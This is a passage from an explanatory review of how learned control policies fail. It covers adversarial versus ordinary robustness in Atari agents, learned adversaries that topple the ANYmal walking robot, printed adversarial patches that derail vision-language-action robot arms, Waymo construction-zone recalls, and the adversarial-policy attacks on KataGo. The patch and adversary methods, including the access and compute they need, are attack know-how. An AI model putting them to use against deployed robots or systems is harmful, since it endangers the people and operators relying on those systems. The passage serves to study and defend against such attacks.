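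Blur and compression remove information, so agents might score lower partly because the game is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) avoids this problem by training agents on the original Atari games and testing them on recoloured or simplified versions, which a reliable agent should play at least as well. The study also tested human players and concluded that the agents are not close to human intelligence.

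### Protection against attacks does not carry over

If attacks and ordinary changes cause failures through the same weakness, a policy that resists attacks should also cope better with ordinary changes. Korkmaz tested this on Bank Heist and Pong with two kinds of protected agent, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. SA-DDQN uses the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, while RADIAL penalises overlap between the possible values of different moves under a bounded attack.

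With the same settings as before, the protected agents did no better than the ordinary agent on most of the changes. Shifting, rotation and perspective all had an impact of at least 0.98 on every agent in both games. The exception was blur, which had an impact on SA-DDQN of only 0.003 in Bank Heist, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary agent, and 0.805 in Pong, compared with 1.000. RADIAL resisted blur no better than the ordinary agent in Bank Heist and slightly better in Pong (0.901).

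These figures don't show which agents are more fragile, because the changes were strong enough to make all of them fail. Korkmaz also varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but had a negligible effect on an ordinary agent. An increase of 3.1 is about 1% of the 0–255 brightness range and three times the largest pixel change that SA-DDQN agents train against. Korkmaz reports the same tendency for contrast, rotation and compression over a wide range of strengths.

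This is the strongest evidence that resistance to attacks does not imply general robustness. It comes from very few games, and the blur result shows that the protected agents are not worse at everything. But preparing agents for the worst case does not always prepare them for unexpected variation.

### Fine patterns and broad tones

Korkmaz explains the result by *spatial frequency*. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, high frequencies describe fine detail, and the zero frequency is the average brightness. If $\mathcal{F}(u,v)$ is the strength of the pattern with $u$ cycles in one direction and $v$ in the other, the energy at frequency $f$ is

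$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\max\{u,v\}=f} |\mathcal{F}(u,v)|^2.$$

The computed attack added energy at high frequencies. Compression removed energy there, while the brightness and perspective changes altered the low frequencies. On this account, adversarial training teaches an agent to ignore fine patterns and rely more on broad tones, so changes to those tones harm its performance more. This account would also explain the blur result, since blur mostly removes fine detail that the agent has learned to ignore.

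Yin and colleagues had found this pattern in image classifiers. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with Gaussian blur from 73% to 82%, but lowered it on foggy images from 90% to 73%. Similarly, Korkmaz found in 2021 that the smallest changes that alter an SA-DDQN agent's action have lower frequencies than those that alter an ordinary agent's action.

Adversarial training also seems to move weaknesses to new places. In the same work, Korkmaz measured how widely an agent's sensitivity is spread over the screen, using a ratio that equals $\sqrt{k}$ when $k$ pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter. In Pong, the ratio was 49.8 for an ordinary agent and 1.95 for an adversarially trained one, equivalent to about 2,480 and 4 pixels out of 7,056.

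The frequency account has limits. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%, though they had expected it to rise. The account also explains only the difference between training methods, not why ordinary agents collapse when the screen moves by a pixel. That collapse has more to do with training on a fixed picture.

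### A shared cause or separate properties?

Research on image classifiers offers two readings of the relationship. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that attacks and failures on noisy images have the same cause. Suppose a classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary, and a clean image lies at distance $d$ from it. If we add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, the image crosses the boundary with probability

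$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A typical noisy version of a small colour image with 3,072 values is at distance $\sigma\sqrt{3{,}072} = 5.54$, more than 20 times as far. For the 28,224 values of a Pong observation, the ratio would be 72. Rare mistakes in heavy noise therefore imply that a tiny chosen change can also cause a mistake.

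Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but the classifiers that Ford and colleagues measured mostly came close to this prediction. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that later proved ineffective against attacks, and none of them improved accuracy on noisy inputs.

We can also use the formula to predict ordinary failures from an attack. Take a linear Pong agent with weights of equal size, and suppose a change of 0.001 per pixel is just enough to alter its move. The length of that change is $0.001 \times 168 = 0.168$, so random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07 would alter the move on 1% of similar frames. This prediction is limited, because an agent can often correct an occasional wrong move and the formula doesn't cover shifts or changes in brightness. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a classifier's accuracy under the most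 severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. They also found a classifier of handwritten digits that had become more robust to small attacks but no better at handling noise.

The other reading is that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions, including sets of unmodified photographs collected separately from the training data. Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues measured *effective robustness*,

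$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are a classifier's accuracy on the standard and the new photographs, and $\beta$ is the new accuracy that one would expect from the standard one. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the best-known test set, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attacks and 0.24 with robustness to artificial changes such as blur and noise. Knowing how well a classifier resisted attacks was practically useless for predicting how well it would handle new photographs.

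The main exception was for neighbouring video frames, which people can barely tell apart. Adversarially trained classifiers did 5 to 7 percentage points better on these than their standard accuracy predicted. But they had lost so much accuracy overall that they still did worse, on average, than comparable classifiers without the training.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes. Random noise spreads in all directions around an image, including the direction of the attack, so the same nearby boundary affects both. A new photograph or a shifted screen is much further from the original image and in a specific direction, so the distance to the nearest boundary has little bearing on the outcome.

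### Tests on agents

Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents mostly support this division. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on teams of agents that control simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. The experiments disturbed the agents' observations with random noise or computed attacks, disturbed their actions in similar ways, or changed physical properties such as mass. Robustness to one kind of observation disturbance correlated much more closely with robustness to other observation disturbances than with robustness to disturbed actions or changed physics.

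The agreement between the noise and attack results is consistent with a shared cause, although part of it may only reflect the teams' skill. Li, Mao and colleagues also found that teams with better normal scores held up better under most kinds of mild disturbance, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) computed the direction in which a tiny change to the image most disturbs an agent's choices over many frames. A score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the direction found on altered frames matches the agent's sensitivity on normal ones. In Freeway, the score was 0.99 for a second set of normal frames, 0.95 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 0.27 under blur and 0.14 under rotation. Blur and rotation thus exposed different sensitivities from the attack. The evidence is less clear in Bank Heist,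 where the attack (0.28) and rotation (0.30) both scored low. Because the score compares each direction only with normal frames, it can't show whether the attack and rotation directions resemble each other.

Wang and Liu (2025) ran a more direct test in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Before the game began, they placed up to three extra items in the kitchen, either at random or where they estimated from the policy's gradients that the items would do the most harm. These changes affect the game itself, not only the agent's observations, and all the resulting kitchens could arise in normal play. The table shows scores averaged over six kitchen layouts.

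| Training | Standard kitchen | Random items | Items chosen to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The ordinary agents lost 88% of their score when a few items were in unexpected places, with no attacker involved. RADIAL helped a little, so robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary changes are not completely unrelated, but it lowered the normal score by a third. Starting the training games from varied kitchens helped much more and barely lowered the normal score. Wang and Liu's method goes further by first teaching the agent to behave in altered kitchens much as it did in the standard one, so that it earns enough reward there to learn from. The last two methods had the advantage of training on the same kinds of change that the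 tests used.

Robustness to one ordinary change does not guarantee robustness to another. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent called PIE-G controlled a simulated robot hand. Its performance fell only modestly further as colour changes and moving backgrounds became more severe, but it fell sharply as the camera moved farther from its original position. Two other agents, VRL3 and CURL, failed almost completely under the colour and background changes but kept more of their performance when the camera moved.

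### Training on varied pictures and levels

*Image augmentation* alters the training images so that the policy cannot rely on their exact appearance. It works best when the alterations resemble the changes the agent later meets. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random filtering, which mainly changes an image's colours, gave better results on tests with new colours, while blending in unrelated photographs gave better results on tests with video backgrounds. *VIGOR* (2026) also found random filtering competitive on colour changes, but uses blended images by default because they better resemble the distractions in real use. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such methods assume the training alterations cover the later changes, and can fail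 when those changes are of a different kind.

Training on a broader mixture of image changes can reduce this problem. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They first removed the brightness and contrast changes that their test included. The classifier's average accuracy on 15 kinds of altered image was 86%, compared with 77% after ordinary training and 81% after adversarial training. Accuracy improved on all but one of the 15.

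Developers can also vary the game itself, often by having a program generate new levels. *CROP* (2023) explains that an agent trained in many environments cannot succeed by overfitting to a few sequences of events, so it has to learn something that carries over to new ones. Changing how the agent views a level can also help. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) gave agents a cropped, shifted and rotated view of simple arcade games. These agents did better on unseen levels, whether designed by people or programs.

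### What an attack result predicts

Nearly all undefended policies fail under a good attack, so a successful attack is weak evidence about how a particular policy will handle ordinary changes. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks defeat 98% of the policies that would fail after a small camera shift and 90% of those that would cope. A successful attack then raises the odds that a policy belongs to the first group by a factor of only $0.98/0.90 \approx 1.09$. The factor will be close to 1 whenever attacks succeed against almost every policy. Korkmaz's five games can't show whether failure under attack predicts failure under ordinary changes, because the ordinary changes did serious damage in all five, leaving no policies that coped to compare against.

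A successful attack is better evidence that a policy will fail under random noise in the same input, because the geometry connects the two, but even then the noise may cause only occasional errors. Resistance to attacks is good evidence that a policy will withstand changes of the same kind and size, but poor evidence that it will withstand a shifted camera or a brighter picture, as the SA-DDQN agents showed.

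Testing an agent directly on a change that developers can foresee is more informative than attacking it. The direct test is also easier, since shifting an image, for example, does not require access to the network. The variety of the agent's training conditions is a better sign of how it will handle unforeseen changes than its score under attack, though even varied training can miss the change that matters.

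## How do learned controllers hold up on real machines?

Learned controllers work well on some real machines, including walking robots and, as part of larger systems, driverless taxis. But a directed search can find sensor errors, no larger than those in normal use, that topple a robot running one of the best walking controllers. Camera-guided robot arms also often fail when somebody moves the camera. Whether a fragile policy is good enough for real use depends heavily on the rest of the system and on where its owners let it operate.

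### A walking robot on flat ground

Developers usually train walking controllers in simulation, where falls can't damage a robot. No simulator matches reality exactly, so they use *domain randomisation*, in which they randomly vary the simulated physics, the sensor noise and the pushes on the robot during training. The policy then has to work under a range of conditions, which the developers hope will include those of the real world.

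Miki and colleagues trained a policy in this way for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and won. Only part of the system is learned. A neural network sets the gait from joint readings, a scan of the ground and the body's estimated orientation. A separate program estimates the orientation from the robot's sensors, and conventional low-level controllers move the joints.

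In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this policy's failures in the field as rare but give no count. They trained a second network, an adversary, to make the robot fall. It could add an error of up to 3° to the estimated orientation and send walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, because real sensor errors do not jump back and forth between extremes.

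The attack destabilised the real robot on flat ground, as it had in simulation. When the orientation error was capped at 2°, the robot kept its balance in both settings. The robot's own estimator is off by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, and by more on slippery or uneven ground, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in operation is not negligible.

The size of the errors supports that conclusion, but their pattern makes it less certain. The adversary saw the robot's state and chose errors and commands to match it. In simulation it could also push the feet with up to 15 newtons. No single kind of disturbance could topple the robot within these limits, but any two together could. A faulty estimator does not coordinate its errors with the operator's joystick, so this failure could be very rare in ordinary use.

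Ordinary tests did not reveal such failures. On a simpler walking policy, Shi and colleagues tried four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis, and the robot never fell in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same limit, toppled it every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

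Domain randomisation helped but was not enough. A policy trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than one trained without them, but an adversary could still defeat it. Training against the adversary worked better. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with the adversary active in 5% of the simulated robots. New adversaries then failed to topple it even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. Robustness barely reduced performance in this case, unlike in many of the simulated tasks described earlier. But retraining does not remove every weakness. In a separate test, a policy retrained against pushes from one side remained vulnerable to pushes from the other.

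A directed search finds far more failures than random testing in some controllers but only slightly more in others. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) slightly changed the physical state of simulated machines and recorded how often the controller then broke a safety limit. For a learned controller of an F-16 fighter jet, random changes caused a violation in 0.01% of cases and a directed search in 2.6%. For one version of the one-legged robot Hopper, the figures were 1.71% and 1.97%.

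Learned control has also succeeded in drone racing. Shi and colleagues cite a racing drone by Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) that competes at the level of human champions, using a controller trained by reinforcement learning. But a race is a short flight around a known course, so it is weak evidence about flight anywhere else.

### Robot arms, printed patches and moved cameras

A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot, usually an arm. Most of these models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from rewards, so their failures are not direct evidence about the reliability of reinforcement learning. They do show how learned policies behave when the input is camera images of a real room.

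Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, printed a computed pattern 18 centimetres square and placed it in the workspace of a real robot arm running OpenVLA, without altering the camera feed. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls, with 50 trials in each condition. The attacker needed queries to the model, some of its internal signals and a recording of the start of the task to compute the pattern.

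The physical trials compared the patch only with an empty workspace, so some of the damage may come from the presence of any unfamiliar object. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by adding a random patch as a control. The patch lay under an object that the robot had to handle, and each condition ran for 400 episodes. A policy called FastWAM succeeded in 95.5% of episodes without a patch, 62.25% with a random patch and 32.5% with a patch optimised against it, so more than half of the loss came from having a patch there at all. A second policy, LaWAM, succeeded in 99% of episodes without a patch and 92.25% with a random one, but the patch optimised on FastWAM cut its success to about 37%, even though the attacker had no access to LaWAM.

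Ordinary changes can do as much damage as attacks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on simulated household tasks under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for five of them, in per cent.

| Policy | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
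| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

Some of the apparent robustness in these tests came from a model that had learned to ignore its instructions. OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but on one set of tasks it also did about as well with no instruction at all. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually carried out the original task.

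Newer policies handle changes in lighting well but still struggle when the camera moves. Six policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 95% success under changed lighting, 58% with a moved camera and 60% with changes to the robot. The policies in *RoboLab* (2026) kept 90% to 100% success as light intensity varied by a factor of 500, but they usually needed the wrist camera close to its normal position. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one policy lost less than two percentage points to lighting, background or sensor noise, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

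*IndustrialVLA-Bench* offers a plausible explanation. New lighting changes how a cup looks but not where it appears in the image, whereas moving the camera changes the movement needed to reach an object at a given position in the image. The results of *M-WAM* (2026) fit this account. In simulation, raising the cameras by five centimetres reduced the performance of ordinary policies by 39 to 57 percentage points, but reduced that of a policy that works with three-dimensional positions by only 6.6. However, that policy received a corrected calibration after the move, which a robot would not have if its camera were knocked accidentally.

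Some camera changes don't lower the overall success rate. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), the mildest rotation turned four successes into failures and four failures into successes across 80 matched pairs of episodes, so the number of successes stayed the same. Training on several viewpoints doesn't always make a robot reliable from a new one. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a real robot with a camera position it had not trained on. After ordinary training on mixed views, the robot placed headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts. Training it to choose the same action from every view raised this to 14. With this training, it also succeeded in all 30 attempts at an easier task, approaching a laptop lid.

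### Driverless taxis

The largest deployment record comes from driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, its vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These are the company's own calculations, based on crash reports that US regulators require.

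Waymo's software relies heavily on neural networks, but its vehicles also use several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, rules about where and when they may drive, and remote staff who can assist. The crash rates measure this whole system, so they cannot isolate the networks' contribution. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, and Waymo's most persistent failure of 2026 occurred on freeways.

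In April, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered active construction areas. The report attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In June, Waymo updated the vehicles' software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, then resumed freeway driving.

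The failures recurred in eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California banned the vehicles from its freeways from 11 November. Waymo soon suspended freeway trips elsewhere too, then recalled 4,488 vehicles, with no remedy so far except to keep them off freeways. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a count of crashes would not include them.

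These are probably off-distribution failures, since closed freeway lanes are rarer than open ones and their layout varies. But the recall report does not describe the training data, and the vehicles may have learned the wrong priorities even if they encountered many construction zones in training. A failure in April 2026 shows that recognising an unusual situation does not ensure a safe response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo vehicle that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it.

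### Why fragile policies can work in the field

Domain randomisation prepares a robot for much of what it will meet by varying conditions at random during training, so it works best against disturbances that resemble those variations. Harmful sequences of disturbances that depend on the robot's posture at each moment are a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so random training may never produce one.

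Feedback protects a controller from isolated mistakes. Let $e_t$ be a machine's distance from its intended path at step $t$, $d_t$ a new disturbance, and $a$ the fraction of the old error that remains after each correction:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d_t, \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

A single disturbance of size $d$ shrinks to $a^k d$ after $k$ steps. If $a = 0.9$, only 12% of it remains after 20 steps. But if the same disturbance recurs at every step, the error grows towards $d/(1-a)$, which is ten times $d$. A controller that would easily correct a brief disturbance can therefore fail under a persistent one.

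An adversary that responds to the machine can disrupt it even more. In one test, a constant push failed to topple the simpler walking robot, so persistence alone does not explain the adversary's success. The adversary could choose each push based on the robot's current posture, much as someone pushing a swing times each push to send it higher.

Learned policies also differ in how well they use feedback. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that robot arms trained by imitation often could not recover from a single wrong movement, because the demonstrations seldom included recoveries. Wang, Han and colleagues found that arms usually did return to their path after the brief deviations that an older type of patch caused, but often not after the persistent deviations that the new patch caused. The new patch did less harm in tasks with short, tightly constrained movements, where the arm could correct small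 deviations before the task ended.

Filters and spare sensors both help because errors that differ between readings tend to cancel. Averaging $n$ readings divides independent noise by $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves a constant error unchanged. The false orientation in the ANYmal attack could change by only 0.3° per step, so averaging a few readings would have removed little of it. Filtering also did little against Wang, Han and colleagues' patch, which in simulation made OpenVLA fail in 81% of episodes without filtering, 79% after image compression and 80% after blurring.

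Redundant sensors offer less protection when they share a cause of error. Suppose two sensors are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a common cause, such as glare, both are wrong at once about 0.11% of the time, or about eleven times as often.

A second camera on the robot arm's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT when Fei and colleagues moved the outside camera. Its success rate was 59.7%, compared with 16.8% for the version without the wrist camera. But the patch used by Liu and colleagues appears in both views, so the second camera receives the same misleading pattern.

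A fleet has a similar problem. Its vehicles run the same software, so seven of them entering construction lanes on one day are not independent accidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a fault that made Waymo vehicles drive past stopped school buses and affected every software release from 20 August 2025 until a fix on 5 November. A different layer, which detects people and avoids collisions, still worked while the vehicles passed the buses, and none of them hit anyone. A backup helps most when it does not depend on the same judgement as the part that failed.

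Restricting where a machine operates is often the best protection against a persistent fault, because it keeps the machine out of the situations that trigger the fault. Waymo responded to the flood by keeping vehicles off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. But a restriction only works if the operator can predict the dangerous situation. An operator can map planned roadworks in advance, but not a police roadblock that moves along a freeway. Rivers reports that one Waymo vehicle tried to overtake such a roadblock in November.

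Fragile policies can also work on real machines because no one is attacking them. The ANYmal adversary needed control of the robot's orientation estimate and its commands, and good security would keep outsiders from getting that access. Security protects camera-guided arms less, because anyone who can put a printed sheet on the table can change what the camera sees. It doesn't protect against difficult conditions that arise without an attacker, such as roadworks.

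### Do conventional controllers do better?

Long before deep learning, engineers often controlled machines with *model predictive control*. The controller uses equations for a robot's motion to predict the results of possible actions, takes the best action, and then plans again. It is easier to understand than a neural network because its designers can inspect the equations.

Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary against a published model predictive controller for the Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, with the same limits on false orientations and commands as for ANYmal. In simulation, the adversary made this robot fall as well. Part of the weakness therefore comes from the task, because any controller that relies on a wrong estimate of which way is up may step in the wrong place.

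The experiment can't show which kind of controller is more robust, because the two robots differ in hardware as well as software. A fair comparison would run both controllers on the same robot and measure the smallest disturbance that topples it under each. Shi and colleagues made that measurement for three learned policies on several kinds of terrain, but not for the conventional controller.

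## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

Wang and colleagues beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, by training an opponent that plays badly but leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones. KataGo's network incorrectly estimates how close this ring is to capture. Researchers have since tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. Some of these attackers win only when KataGo searches little, but others still win often when it searches far more than it needs to beat any human.

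### Capture, life and KataGo's search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group is *alive* if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played into either one would have no liberties. A group that cannot escape capture is *dead*, even while its stones remain on the board.

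Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these experiments, players score a point for each of their stones and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules remove dead stones only inside provably safe territory, so players have to capture dead stones anywhere else.

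KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search examines one new position at a time. It starts from the current board and follows moves it has already examined until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. At KataGo's own turns it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

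$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate over the positions examined after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after $c$, $N$ is the total for all moves from that point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. At the opponent's turns, the search looks for the replies that are worst for KataGo. After searching, KataGo usually plays the move it examined most. Its number of *visits* is the number of positions it examines per move.

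The search can correct the network's mistakes, but the network also guides the search. If the network gives a refutation a low probability and rates the positions leading to it as safe, the search may take a very long time to find it.

Wang and colleagues mainly attacked KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that above 128 visits it plays better than any human. At 512 visits they put it more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. These estimates rest on a chain of results between programs, with only a few games against professionals at one end of the chain.

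### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network to beat it. The new network played against KataGo but learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also uses a tree search. An ordinary search picks the opponent's moves the same way it picks its own. At each of KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead runs KataGo's network and draws a move from the resulting probabilities, so it can find plans that work only because KataGo replies wrongly. This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

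An adversary that started with random weights would lose almost every game to a strong opponent and have few wins to learn from, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, and the adversary started against an early, weak one, moving on to the next each time it won more than half of its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits per move. The adversary also had to predict details such as which player would own each point at the end of the game, so it learned something even from games it lost.

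### The passing trick

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It took one corner and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary's corner counted as territory, but much of KataGo's far larger area did not, because it still contained the adversary's stones.

This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took about 20 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated a winning chance of over 99.5% and an average lead of about 135 points, although KataGo was one move away from losing by 86 points. The adversary's small network predicted the score of these games almost exactly, so a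 neural network can judge these positions.

KataGo passed and lost under the rules it was set to play, so the pass can't be defended on the grounds that a human would also regard the scattered stones as dead. The network receives the scoring rules as an input and had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo follow human conventions.

A small amount of search defeats this attack. With the exact model of KataGo's replies, the adversary won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 search visits, 8% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

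Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own provably safe territory. The adversary then lost every game, and KataGo's ordinary play was almost as strong as before. But the patch also stops KataGo from passing in some positions where it should. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched KataGo, although it lost to the unpatched one.

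### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo. This produced the *cyclic attack*, which also works against the unpatched version.

The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, fills its last liberties, and captures all of it. The capture is usually large enough to decide the game.

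Wang and colleagues describe one such game. KataGo had 1,600 visits per move, and by move 10 it estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. The adversary started the small inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring and won easily until move 189. The team's Go expert judged that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. In typical games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% most of the time and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

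The table shows results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary itself used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The sample at ten million visits was only 50 games, so the attack's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because a search that large takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

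Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Finding the attack therefore took far less computing power than training KataGo, but it still took a lot, as well as unlimited practice games against a frozen copy.

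More search helps KataGo against the attack. The team's expert took ten positions from games against an early version of the adversary, where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But the final version of the adversary, trained against deeper search, set traps that were harder to see in time. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and even with a billion visits it chose a losing move in all five.

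### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won a few games against two other superhuman programs without further training. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). These rates are low, partly because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

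Humans transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else ran, then the strongest one available on the online server KGS. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

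The weakness therefore does not depend on exact sequences of moves or on the details of one network. An attacker can also develop the attack on a program that anyone can download, then use it against one they cannot inspect.

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games on KGS it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No single scale of skill can account for all three results, which shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being better at Go overall.

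The adversary's search predicted how KataGo would reply even when its opponent was human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversary often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

Timbers and colleagues used a similar attack against a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the victim had 800 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this victim's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

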